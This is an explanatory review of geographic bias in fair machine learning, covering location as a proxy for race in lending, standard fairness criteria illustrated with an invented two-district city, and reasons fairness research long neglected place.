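# Geographic Bias in Fair Machine Learning: Why It Was Neglected and What Is Lost When Location Is an Ordinary Feature

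## Location, protected groups and the usual measures of fairness

Banks, insurers, retailers and public agencies use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which customers see an offer. A machine-learning model derives a rule from records of past cases and applies it to new people. Fair machine learning is the study of whether such rules unjustly disadvantage some people, and of how to measure and remove the disadvantage. Most of this research concerns protected attributes, the characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination in a given domain. In the United States, these include race, sex and national origin in housing, credit and employment.

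A home address is not a legally protected characteristic. Lenders and insurers may generally take location into account, and many do, because risks and costs differ from place to place. But people of different races, origins and incomes tend to live in different places, so a model with access to the address also has indirect access to much of the information the law forbids it to use.

### How a model takes in location

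The simplest location input is a zone, meaning any area used to group people, such as a ZIP code, a census tract (a small area defined by the US Census Bureau) or a cell of a grid laid over a map. The model receives the zone as a label with thousands of possible values. Drawing the borders differently can change a measured disparity.

Other models take coordinates, or the distance to some point such as the nearest bank branch. In *Position*, which argues for studying location as a fairness problem in its own right, Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) point out that straight-line distance often misstates the distance by road, and that two houses equally far from a hospital by road can have very different travel times.

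Location is harder to spot in derived features. A lender that never stores a ZIP code may still use the area's crime rate or median house price. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes an advertising network that used browsing, shopping and location to sort visitors to a website into 66 market segments, with names like "White Picket Fences". A credit-card company then chose which card to show based on the visitor's segment rather than their address.

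### Why an address carries information about race, origin and income

Redlining means denying or restricting loans, insurance or services in neighbourhoods because of who lives there. Congress outlawed it in housing with the Fair Housing Act of 1968, but the settlement pattern it helped create remains.

Logan and Stults (2021), in *Metropolitan Segregation*, found from the 2020 census that the typical white resident of a US metropolitan area lives in a neighbourhood that is 69% white and 9% Black, while the typical Black resident lives in one that is 34% white and 41% Black. In metropolitan Detroit, the average Black resident's tract is three-quarters Black. Sociologists measure segregation with the index of dissimilarity, the percentage of one group that would have to move for both groups to be spread evenly across neighbourhoods. The index for Black and white Americans fell from 77 in 1980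 to 55 in 2020, though it still exceeds 70 in New York, Chicago and Detroit. *The changing spatial pattern of metropolitan racial segregation, 1900–2020* dates the peak of segregation to around 1960 and puts its present level below that of 1930.

Immigrants also cluster, so a neighbourhood is a clue to national origin. Income affects where people live, but it does not explain the racial pattern. Saxena and colleagues cite ethnographic work finding that Black families with incomes of at least $100,000 tend to live in neighbourhoods with the same disadvantages as those of white families with incomes of $30,000 or less. Families with housing vouchers often stay in poor, segregated areas even when the voucher would cover rent in a better area, because landlords elsewhere turn them away.

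### Proxies

The following example uses an invented city with two districts, West and East, and 1,000 loan applicants in each. Group A makes up 90% of the applicants in West, and group B makes up 90% of those in East.

A proxy is a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. District is a strong proxy here, since guessing "A" for West and "B" for East is right nine times in ten. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of proxies by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. District alone would score 0.90. For datasets common in fairness research, the paper reports 0.98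 for ethnicity in one on violent crime and 0.68 for race in one on employment.

An average of this kind can hide a lot when the feature is a ZIP code, because most ZIP codes in a region may be mixed while a few belong almost entirely to one group, and a flexible model can single out those few. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore finds a feature's most revealing value and measures how much it shifts the odds of group membership. In the invented city, the odds that an applicant belongs to group B start at 1 to 1 and rise to 9 to 1 once the address is known to be in East, a factor of nine. Sharma prefers this factor to a fixed probability cut-off because a rule that flags a feature only at 95% certainty would hardly ever flag one for revealing membership in a small group. The rule requires a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for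 a group that makes up 3%.

The US Federal Reserve, as Sharma reports, uses a narrower definition, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. A ZIP code where a large employer has just closed predicts missed payments whatever the residents' race, so it would be a proxy under the broad definition but not the narrow one. Fairness research usually uses the broad definition, which does not settle whether using a proxy is wrong. Under US law, that depends on intent and on unjustified effects.

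Auditors use the same correlation. Car lenders and most other non-mortgage lenders in the US generally may not ask customers their race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, estimates it when checking for discrimination. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* describes the practice. The usual method combines surname and address by Bayes' rule. If 80% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, the estimate rises to 97% if the applicant lives in East and falls to 31% if the applicant lives in West. Such estimates are often wrong. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) compared seven methods on 267,212 small-business loans with self-reported race, and all seven overcounted white owners and undercounted Black owners.

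### One lender, several verdicts

Suppose the lender's model approves 70% of applicants in West and 40% in East, and within each district the rate is the same for both groups. Of the 1,000 applicants in group A, 900 live in West, where 630 get a loan, and 100 live in East, where 40 do. That makes 670 approvals, or 67%. Group B has 100 applicants in West and 900 in East, so it gets 70 approvals in West and 360 in East, or 43%.

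Group fairness is the requirement that some chosen statistic of a model's decisions be equal across groups, and the oldest choice of statistic is the approval rate. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and G for the applicant's group. Demographic parity then requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

The lender misses it by 24 points, which is the product of two differences. West is home to 90% of group A but only 10% of group B, a difference of 0.8, and the districts' approval rates differ by 0.3. In a city of two districts, the first difference is the index of dissimilarity, here 80 on a scale of 100. At the national figure of 55, the same approval rates would produce a gap of 16.5 points.

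Conditional parity asks for equal rates only after holding some permitted factor L fixed:

Demographic parity conditional on location holds when groups A and B have the same probability of a positive prediction within every location: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = B) for every value l, where Ŷ is the prediction, L is location and G is the protected group.

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) traces the idea to work by Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders from 2011 and illustrates it with loans, where group should make no difference among applicants with the same income. If L is the district instead of income, the lender passes, because the model approves 70% of both group A and group B in West and 40% of both in East. These are the same 1,100 approvals that failed demographic parity, and they pass here only because district now counts as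 an ordinary permitted feature.

The same pattern appeared in graduate admissions at Berkeley, which Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Within departments, women did as well as men or slightly better. But students choose their department, whereas a family that cannot afford to leave East, or that landlords in West turn away, has not chosen its district in the same sense. The Berkeley reasoning therefore does not automatically apply to location. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker who picks the permitted factor can game the test, and recommends leaving the choice to experts in the domain or in the law.

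Both criteria disregard whether applicants would have repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to demographic parity on this ground. It allows a lender to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other so long as the percentages match, and it rules out even a perfect forecast when repayment rates differ. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. Their criterion of equal opportunity requires that good borrowers have the same chance in both groups:

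Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Equalised odds extends the demand to those who would default:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 0 and y = 1.

The approval counts alone do not show whether either criterion is met. If the model approves exactly the applicants who would repay, every good borrower gets a loan and no bad one does, so both criteria hold despite the 24-point gap. Suppose instead that 70% of each group would repay in both districts, and that the model approves all of these people in West but only 40 of every 70 in East. Then 670 of group A's 700 good borrowers get loans, or 96%, against 430 of group B's 700, or 61%. A real lender would struggle to tell the two cases apart, because it rejects most applicants in East and never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

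Individual fairness drops groups altogether and requires that people who are alike in relevant respects receive similar decisions. Dwork and colleagues write it as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where M(x) stands for the odds of each outcome for person x, D measures how far apart two sets of odds are, and d measures how unlike two people are for the task at hand. Treat the lender's model as a lottery with a 70% chance in West and a 40% chance in East. Two applicants who are identical except for their address then face odds that lie 0.3 apart. Whether that is unfair depends on d. If address is irrelevant to a loan, d is zero and the lender fails; if living in East counts as a real difference of 0.3 or more, it passes. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply d, in public and open to revision. The formula itself has no view on addresses, any more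 than conditional parity does.

### Why deleting the column is not enough

Fairness through unawareness means leaving protected attributes out of a model and regarding the result as fair. The invented lender already does this by leaving group out of its model, yet the gap is still 24 points.

Deleting the district column too would work only if nothing else in the data revealed the district. Suppose the model still has each applicant's distance to a shopping centre, which identifies the right district for 95% of them. If the model still approves 70% of applicants who appear to live in West and 40% of those who appear to live in East, the actual approval rates become 68.5% in West and 41.5% in East, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 24 points to 21.6. If distance identifies the right district for a share p of applicants, and its errors are spread evenly, the gap is 0.24 × (2p − 1).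 It disappears only at p = 0.5, when distance predicts the district no better than a coin toss.

Weak stand-ins for location can identify it more accurately in combination. A single feature that identifies the district 80% of the time leaves a gap of 14 points. Three such features with independent errors, combined by majority vote, are right 90% of the time and leave a gap of 19 points.

Hardt and colleagues call features that duplicate a protected attribute redundant encodings. Dwork and colleagues class redlining as discrimination by redundant encoding, since a bank that turns away a neighbourhood can discriminate by race without using race as a variable. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) doubt that complete blindness to race is possible, because it is hard to find legitimate features that are not at least partly correlated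 with it.

Ceccon and colleagues tested how much harm the remaining features can do when the protected attribute is removed. They corrupted the training data by changing favourable outcomes for the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones, then trained models without the protected attribute. In a dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000, the other features predict gender with a score of 0.93. Flipping all of the women's favourable outcomes widened the gap in approval rates among people who deserved approval from 8 points to 55. In the employment dataset, where the score for race is 0.68, the same corruption widened the gap from 5 points to 9, a change small enough to be noise. Removing the most revealing features one at a time weakened the effect, so deletion does help where proxies are strong. The corruption was artificial and extreme, but a lender whose past records reflect redlining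 has a milder version of the same problem.

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and vendors in US consumer finance. Interviewees described green, yellow and red lists of variables, with the red ones barred from models. When a model still produced a disparity, most of the firms' staff reported removing one input at a time and retraining. This works poorly against features that act as a set. Removing one of the three stand-ins above, for example, still leaves a gap of 14 points. Interviewees also complained that regulators had not prescribed an exact method for testing disparities or a clear threshold for how much predictive performance a lender should give up to reduce them.

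Removing every feature that hints at location can make a model less accurate. Saxena and colleagues concede that a ZIP code's crime rate may bear on the value of a mortgaged house, and Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, notes that models predict worse without their proxies. Leaving out protected attributes can also skew predictions. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a large US online lender with access to every input of its underwriting model, and found that the model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors but would break fair-lending law.

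## Why fairness research left location out

An address reveals much about a person's race, origin and income, and lenders, insurers and retailers use addresses every day. But researchers in fair machine learning have run most of their experiments on other attributes, and mostly on data without addresses.

### How rarely location appears

Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022), in *Software Fairness*, reviewed 164 papers that treat fairness as a property of software. Age, race, gender and country account for 79.5% of the work, and age, race and gender alone for 72.5%. (A summary box in the survey omits "country" but keeps the 79.5%, so the round figure of 80% for the other three is too high.) Their table of attributes includes even work experience and law-school grades, with one paper each, but not ZIP code or neighbourhood. "Country" here means nationality. A typical test checks whether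 a program rates a sentence about an American man differently from the same sentence about a Chinese man.

In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) reviewed 280 experiments from 142 publications, covering 36 tabular datasets. They could identify the protected attributes in 233 of the experiments. Neighbourhood appears only in a footnote, in a short list of unusual attributes that also includes alcohol consumption and body-mass index.

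No survey has set out to count papers on location, so no percentage is available. The existing surveys also cover only parts of the field, and they overlap because Simson and colleagues built their sample on an earlier one. But researchers working on location describe similar neglect. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness in Space-Time* (Flynn, Guha and colleagues, 2022) called discussion of applications involving place and time "largely absent" from the fairness literature. *B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) still described the field as often ignoring spatial dependence.

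### The attributes in the statute book

Researchers may have left location out because they took their list of protected attributes from anti-discrimination law, which does not mention addresses. For example, *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses age, sex and race as protected attributes in the COMPAS dataset, and describes that choice as "grounded in anti-discrimination laws". The dataset, which the newsroom ProPublica released in 2016, contains scores that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

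Simson and colleagues compared six international human-rights instruments with US fair-lending law and EU fair-hiring law. None of the eight prohibits discrimination by neighbourhood. The closest is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which mentions the territory to which a person belongs, but Simson and colleagues classify this as ethnic origin.

The law cannot be the whole explanation, though, because researchers also neglect attributes that it does protect. All eight texts cover religion, but none of the 36 datasets records it. Three datasets record a disability or health condition, but no experiment used one as a protected attribute. Five of the six human-rights instruments protect property or economic status, which the datasets record more often but researchers seldom treat as protected. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social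 Determinants* (2025) argues more broadly that the field, by auditing along race, sex, gender and age, has neglected the social conditions that disadvantage people. On this view, location is one of several things the field has left out.

Researchers can also use a protected attribute out of habit, even when the data don't support it. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) found several papers that use sex as the protected attribute in German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, although existing documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover sex from it (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*).

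### What the standard datasets say about place

Fabris and colleagues examined 558 articles from 2014 to June 2021 and found 226 datasets in use, over 100 of which were used only once. With one exception, the four most popular datasets contain little information about where people live.

| Dataset | Articles using it | What a record describes | What it says about place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | A respondent to a 1994 US census survey | Country of origin, but no state, city or neighbourhood |
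| COMPAS | 81 | A defendant | All from Broward County, Florida; no address |
| German Credit | 35 | A borrower | Time at the current address, but not where it is |
| Communities and Crime | 26 | A whole US community | The community is the record |

Adult's share looks modest here because the 558 articles include work on images and text. Its share is much higher among papers on correcting biased classifiers, the models that sort people into categories such as "approve" and "reject". *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found Adult in 77% of 324 publications with experiments, COMPAS in 51% and German Credit in 30%. The survey recommends using at least Adult and COMPAS because researchers need the same data to compare new methods with older ones. According to *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 90% of fairness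 papers use no more than three datasets.

So a researcher who followed the usual practice could not have studied location. The datasets are good evidence of what the experiments could contain, but weaker evidence of why researchers kept choosing such data. Communities and Crime, the exception in the table, was available all along, but researchers tend to turn this dataset about places into one about race. For example, *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) derives race, as a protected attribute, from the proportions of racial groups in each community.

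The same thing happens with newer data. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGround, a corpus of 44 tabular datasets with software that prepares them for fairness experiments. It includes US mortgage applications and New York police stops, where place clearly matters. In the sample collection recommended for testing, the sensitive attributes are sex and race for the mortgage data, and sex, race and age for the police stops. FairGround also includes three versions of the COMPAS data that ProPublica analyzed, but not the data from ProPublica's analysis of car-insurance premiums by ZIP code, published a year later.

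FairGround also gives the best measure of which countries fairness data come from. Nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States, six come from Portugal and four from Germany. Simson and colleagues put together a collection of ten datasets, each from a different country, and call even that insufficient. This gap is separate from the missing addresses, because data from a hundred countries could still include nothing about the neighbourhoods within them.

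### Data for every state

The shortage of geographic data eased in 2021. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced Adult back to its source, a Census Bureau survey with more than 400 variables, of which Adult keeps 14. They also found a flaw in its central task, predicting who earns more than $50,000. In 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th for Black Americans and the 89th for women. A simple model can therefore score well on both groups by predicting "below" for nearly everyone. One such model was right for 85% of all people, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women.

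As a replacement, Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which reaches about 3.5 million households a year. The tasks concern income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018.

They then used the income task to test whether fairness corrections work equally well in different states. In each state they trained an ordinary model and applied three standard corrections to bring it closer to demographic parity between racial groups. The effects differed widely. One method, which recodes the data before training, cut the violation by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another, which sets a separate cut-off score for each group after training, reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close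 to 5% in others.

The results were even less predictable when Ding and colleagues trained models in one state and tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap both changed substantially, and either could rise or fall. Cut-offs that gave groups equal rates in the home state could give them unequal rates elsewhere, because they were fitted to each group's jobs, hours and schooling in the home state. Where those differ, the same cut-offs let a different share of each group through. Time mattered much less, as models trained on national data from 2014 were only slightly less accurate by 2018 and the racial gap hardly changed.

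A company that operates nationally also has to decide where to apply a correction. Ding and colleagues compared one national model with separate models for each state. The gap below is the share of white people whom the model predicts to earn over $50,000, minus the same share for Black people.

| Method | National: accuracy | National: gap | State by state: accuracy | State by state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
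| No correction | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Recoding the data | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Separate cut-offs | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Working state by state was about one point more accurate and no worse for parity. The national gap in the last row also nearly vanished, which is surprising because equal rates within each state do not guarantee equal rates overall. In the invented city, equal rates within the two districts still left a gap of 24 points. The national result suggests that Black and white Americans are not sorted across states in the way they are sorted across neighbourhoods. These results show that place matters for fairness corrections, but they do not measure the effect of an address, because a state is too large a unit to capture segregation.

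*Retiring Adult* therefore weakens the claim that researchers simply lacked geographic data, at least after 2021, but it did not make location a standard attribute. Ten of FairGround's 44 datasets come from it, and wherever the recommended collections include them, the sensitive attribute is race. Researchers also still use Adult. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests its method on Adult and COMPAS as "canonical" benchmarks and divides people by race, age and sex, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls Adult the standard benchmark.

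### Methods built for a few groups

Many fairness methods need a protected attribute with only two values, or a handful. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) uses sex because some of its algorithms accept only binary attributes, and sex was the only binary protected attribute in all three of its datasets. Soremekun and colleagues believe that age, race and gender are popular because they are in most tabular datasets and easy to manipulate, though this is their interpretation of other researchers' choices.

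Location fits such methods badly. Saxena and colleagues give the example of Fair-PCA, which compresses many columns of data into a few without representing one group much worse than another. To guarantee this for k groups, it needs k + 1 columns. That means three columns for two sexes but 1,001 for 1,000 ZIP codes, which defeats the purpose of compressing the data.

Sample size is a further obstacle. The United States has more than 30,000 ZIP codes. If Adult had recorded them, its 48,842 people would average fewer than two per code, far too few to estimate an approval rate for each. Software defaults reflect the same limits. FairGround keeps at most 200 distinct values in any categorical column and lumps the rest together, so it would merge most of a national ZIP-code column into a single category. For their experiments with the corpus, Simson and colleagues converted every dataset to two-valued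 form because some of the seven methods they compared accepted only that form.

The usual methods also assume that records are independent, meaning that one person's outcome is unrelated to another's. Spatial data break this assumption because of spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby people or places to have similar values. Suppose an auditor compares two groups of 1,000 applicants whose true approval rates are both 50%. If all the outcomes are independent, a gap of 4.4 points or more arises by chance about 5% of the time, and auditors conventionally treat a gap that large as a sign of a real difference. If instead each group lives in its own ten neighbourhoods, with 100 applicants in each, and outcomes within a neighbourhood have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of each group's approval rate is multiplied by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six. A gap of at least 4.4 points then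 arises by chance about 42% of the time.

Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research in which tests that ignored spatial clustering raised more false alarms than they should have. But no one appears to have given autocorrelation as a reason for leaving location out. Researchers can ignore it and compute the usual statistics, and some probably do. So autocorrelation explains why good work on location is hard better than it explains why there was so little work of any kind.

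### Proxies, privacy and separate literatures

Three other explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is circumstantial.

Researchers may have thought that existing methods already handled location. Redlining has been a stock example in the field since at least 2011, when Dwork and colleagues discussed it. Anyone who learned the subject from such examples would see an address as one proxy among many, to be dealt with by measuring outcomes for the protected group itself. Saxena and colleagues describe two common treatments of proxies, altering them and dropping them, and neither gives location any special status. They also list the view that existing methods suffice among the objections to their position, but they name no one who holds it, so it may be widespread or just an objection they anticipated. If the view is correct, the field lost less by neglecting location than the counts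 suggest.

The standard experiments use data without addresses, so their results may be a poor guide to how the same methods behave at a lender that has them. Simson and colleagues looked for the properties of a dataset that best predict how a fairness method will perform. They found that the ease of guessing the sensitive attribute from the other columns mattered for all seven methods, and an address can make that guess much easier.

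Privacy limits some data. The Census Bureau restricts the geographic detail in the records that Ding and colleagues used, to protect respondents' identities. The smallest area attached to a record has at least 100,000 residents, while a typical census tract has about 4,000. Researchers can't use those files to study neighbourhoods, but privacy does not explain the wider neglect of location. European data-protection law places special restrictions on data about ethnic origin but not on addresses, yet researchers study race and ethnicity far more than location. Simson and colleagues conclude that data protection does not fully account for which attributes researchers use. Public data with finer geography also exist, such as the Uber trip data and the open data of Chicago and New York that Flynn and colleagues mention.

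The last explanation is that the people who knew most about place published in other fields. Geographers identified the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP) in 1934 and named it in 1979. The problem is that a statistical result depends on the size and boundaries of the zones used. Saxena and colleagues cite mid-1990s work on housing segregation by the legal scholar Michael Schill and the economist Susan Wachter, and later studies in transport geography and economics. They complain that fairness research on location has made little use of this work.

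Spatial inequality was a mature subject long before fair machine learning existed, but geographers had no ready-made methods for auditing algorithms. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026) reviews the risks of using language models in geographic information systems, the software that stores and analyses maps. It rates spatial bias as the least operationalised of the issues it covers and finds no deployed tools to detect or reduce it in these systems.

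Counts of how often fairness research neglected location also depend on which venues they cover. Fabris and colleagues drew their articles mainly from seven conferences on fairness, machine learning, data mining and computer vision, so a paper at a database or geography conference would not have appeared in their survey. But the fields were never sharply separated. Soremekun and colleagues found that 23.4% of their papers on software fairness came from data-mining and database venues, against 14.1% from the general AI and machine-learning conferences.

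### Spatial fairness as a subject of its own

Papers on "spatial fairness", meaning fairness with respect to location, began to appear around 2022. In *Fairness by "Where"*, Xie, He and colleagues (2022) trained models to perform evenly across a map. Their examples were agriculture, disaster response and urban planning, where a model may work well in one region and badly in another. They presented the work at a general AI conference, so the subject was not entirely confined to database and spatial-computing research.

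Much of the other early work came from database researchers. *Models and Mechanisms for Spatial Data Fairness* (Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi, 2023), published in the proceedings of a leading database conference, covers rules based on zones and rules based on distance, such as a shop's offer of vouchers to customers within a certain range. Sacharidis and colleagues (2023) searched maps for areas where a model's rate of favourable decisions differs significantly from the rate around them. In 2024, Shaham and colleagues proposed a way to redraw neighbourhoods so that a model's predicted probabilities are about equally reliable in each.

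In 2022, Flynn and colleagues, most of them at AT&T, sorted the causes of spatial bias into five kinds. Some harms, such as flooding, fall unevenly because of geography. People carry prejudiced mental maps of which areas are safe or desirable. Groups cluster in different neighbourhoods, which then receive different services. Data are missing more often for some areas than others. Finally, past decisions influence new ones, so a firm that puts few car-charging stations in an area will see little demand there and build even fewer. One of their examples combines clustering and missing data. The makers of the game *Pokémon Go* placed its stops using locations that players of an older game had submitted, and the stops ended up disproportionately in majority-white neighbourhoods.

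In a position paper first posted in 2024, Saxena and colleagues describe the existing research as a handful of papers, and object that most of them consider fairness between places without checking whether any protected group benefits. The 2026 programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, lists the paper. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing decisions about people in places, already cites the proceedings version.

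Researchers have since begun to question the idea that each person has a single location. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) audits models by where people go day to day as well as where they live. Jafta and colleagues replace zones with a smooth surface that estimates racial make-up, with a margin of uncertainty, at each point on the map. They then examine whether differences in outcome between similarly qualified people follow differences on that surface. The two papers define spatial fairness differently. The first treats location as the protected attribute, while Jafta and colleagues keep the protected group and use location to describe its members' surroundings.

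## The case that existing fairness methods are enough

A separate subject of spatial fairness makes sense only if the older methods miss something, and there is a good argument that they don't. The law protects race and national origin, not addresses. If a lender records each applicant's race, an auditor can compare approval rates by race and find any gap without knowing what caused it, whether that was the district, the distance to a shopping centre or some combination that nobody suspected.

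In the invented city, a plain demographic parity check revealed the 24-point gap without a map. If the decisions stayed the same, moving the line between West and East would not change the number of approvals in each group. Comparing outcomes by race is also close to what lenders already do. Black and colleagues found that lenders have basic anti-discrimination routines that most other industries lack, although the tests differ widely between firms.

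### Correcting a model by group

An auditor who finds a gap can ask the lender to retrain its model under a constraint. Training normally searches for the rule that makes the fewest errors on past cases. Under a constraint, it considers only rules that keep the gap between groups within a limit, say 5 points. In the invented city, the racial gap is 0.8 times the difference between the districts' approval rates, so those rates may now differ by at most 6.25 points. A lender that still wants to make 1,100 loans would approve about 58% of applicants in West and 52% in East, instead of 70% and 40%. This works even if nobody has identified district as a source of bias, because limiting the racial gap also limits how much district can affect approvals.

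For this the lender needs to know race only in its training records. Post-processing instead adjusts the decisions of a finished model. Hardt, Price and Srebro's version sets a separate cut-off score for each group. To reach parity with the same number of loans, the lender would raise group A's cut-off until 550 of its applicants pass instead of 670, and lower group B's until 550 pass instead of 430. This closes the gap exactly, but the lender has to know the race of every new applicant and use it in the decision, which US fair-lending law forbids.

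A lender can also repair proxies instead of deleting them, since deletion works poorly when several weak proxies remain. Proxy repair transforms the features until they no longer indicate an applicant's group. A common method for numeric features, such as distance to a bank branch, works by rank. If the median applicant lives 1 mile from a branch in group A and 3 miles away in group B, both get the value 2, and the lender does the same at every other rank. The distances then have the same distribution in both groups, and the order of people within each group does not change.

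District has no ranks, so the lender would have to change the labels. It could relabel 400 of group A's West applicants as East and 400 of group B's East applicants as West, so that half of each group appears to live in each district. The model then approves 55% of both groups, which closes the gap in this toy case, although Saxena and colleagues call repair ineffective in practice. But the label is now wrong for 800 of the 2,000 applicants, so it is a poor predictor of anything that really differs between the districts, such as flood risk. The lender also needs each new applicant's race to do the relabelling, and it has to repair all the features together, since a combination of separately repaired columns can still reveal the group.

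### Gaps that cancel out

All of these tools target a citywide gap, which can be zero even when the lender treats neighbours very differently. Another invented city has two districts, North and South, with 500 applicants from each group in each district.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
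| South | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Whole city | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |

An auditor would find no gap in approval rates between the groups or between the districts. District is not a proxy for group, because each group makes up half of each district, so there is no proxy to remove or repair. But within each district the groups' approval rates are 20 points apart. A model that never sees race could produce this pattern if it rewarded applicants in North for a work history common in group A and penalised applicants in South for the same history. Group B's higher approval rate in South does not help its applicants in North.

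*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the same pattern with race and gender. A hypothetical classifier that accepts only Black men and white women accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common corrections such as reweighting the training data often satisfy the fairness test for each attribute separately but fail it for combinations of attributes.

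Kearns and colleagues' remedy, subgroup fairness, is to check a very large collection of groups, including combinations. For every group g in the collection, it requires

Pr(g) × |Pr(Ŷ = 1 | g) − Pr(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ γ,

where Pr(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is a tolerance. Group B's applicants in North are a quarter of all applicants, and their approval rate is 10 points below the average, so the left-hand side is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. A lender with a tolerance of 0.01 fails, and one with a tolerance of 0.05 passes.

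Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can always find the worst-treated group. Their proof also shows that ordinary learning algorithms can do the search, and these usually work well in practice. To correct a model, one algorithm proposes a classifier, another finds the group with the worst violation, and the process repeats with a penalty for that group. The researchers tested this on Communities and Crime, a dataset whose records are whole communities. They roughly equalised false positive rates across all the groups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes can define, and the classifiers still made useful predictions.

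Multicalibration applies a similar idea to a model's probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of repaying do repay. Calibration over a whole district still allows a kind of redlining. Suppose 40% of applicants in East would repay, and the model gives every one of them a score of 40%. The scores are calibrated in East, but a careful borrower there gets the same score as a reckless one. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) use a similar example in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to argue for calibration within each of many overlapping groups. If one of those groups is people in East who have held the same job for five years, and 80% of them repay, a score of 40% is too low for them and the model isn't multicalibrated.

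The multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts from any model and looks for a group and a score level where the predicted and actual rates differ by more than a tolerance. It shifts those people's scores to match the actual rate and repeats until no such group is left. They proved that the result is no less accurate than the lender's original model, measured by squared error. But multicalibration does not guarantee equal approval rates. If repayment really differs between West and East, a multicalibrated model can keep the whole 24-point gap.

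An auditor can add places to the collection of groups being checked, and computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses in hundreds of models. The user names features instead of groups, and decision trees search those features for sets of people whose scores are off. In a test with 1,000 groups, the method needed about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,292 and 5,019 for two older methods. This is strong evidence for the view that existing methods are enough, since a lender could supply coordinates along with race and let the trees search for places where its scores are off.

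### The right regions, with enough people in them

The search covers only what someone includes in it. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that standard multicalibration guarantees extend only to groups that the user specified beforehand or the algorithm flagged while running. Tax and colleagues tested their method on 11 datasets and list no location among the protected attributes, although seven of the datasets come from the census survey that Ding and colleagues used to compare states.

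Automatic ways of generating groups can also miss regions. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, pick features at random and split people at the median value. If a feature's values have no natural order, they shuffle them first. ZIP codes entered as plain labels would be shuffled, so each group would be scattered across the map and would form a connected region only by luck. Splitting on latitude and longitude would give rectangles, which is better, though few redlined neighbourhoods are rectangular.

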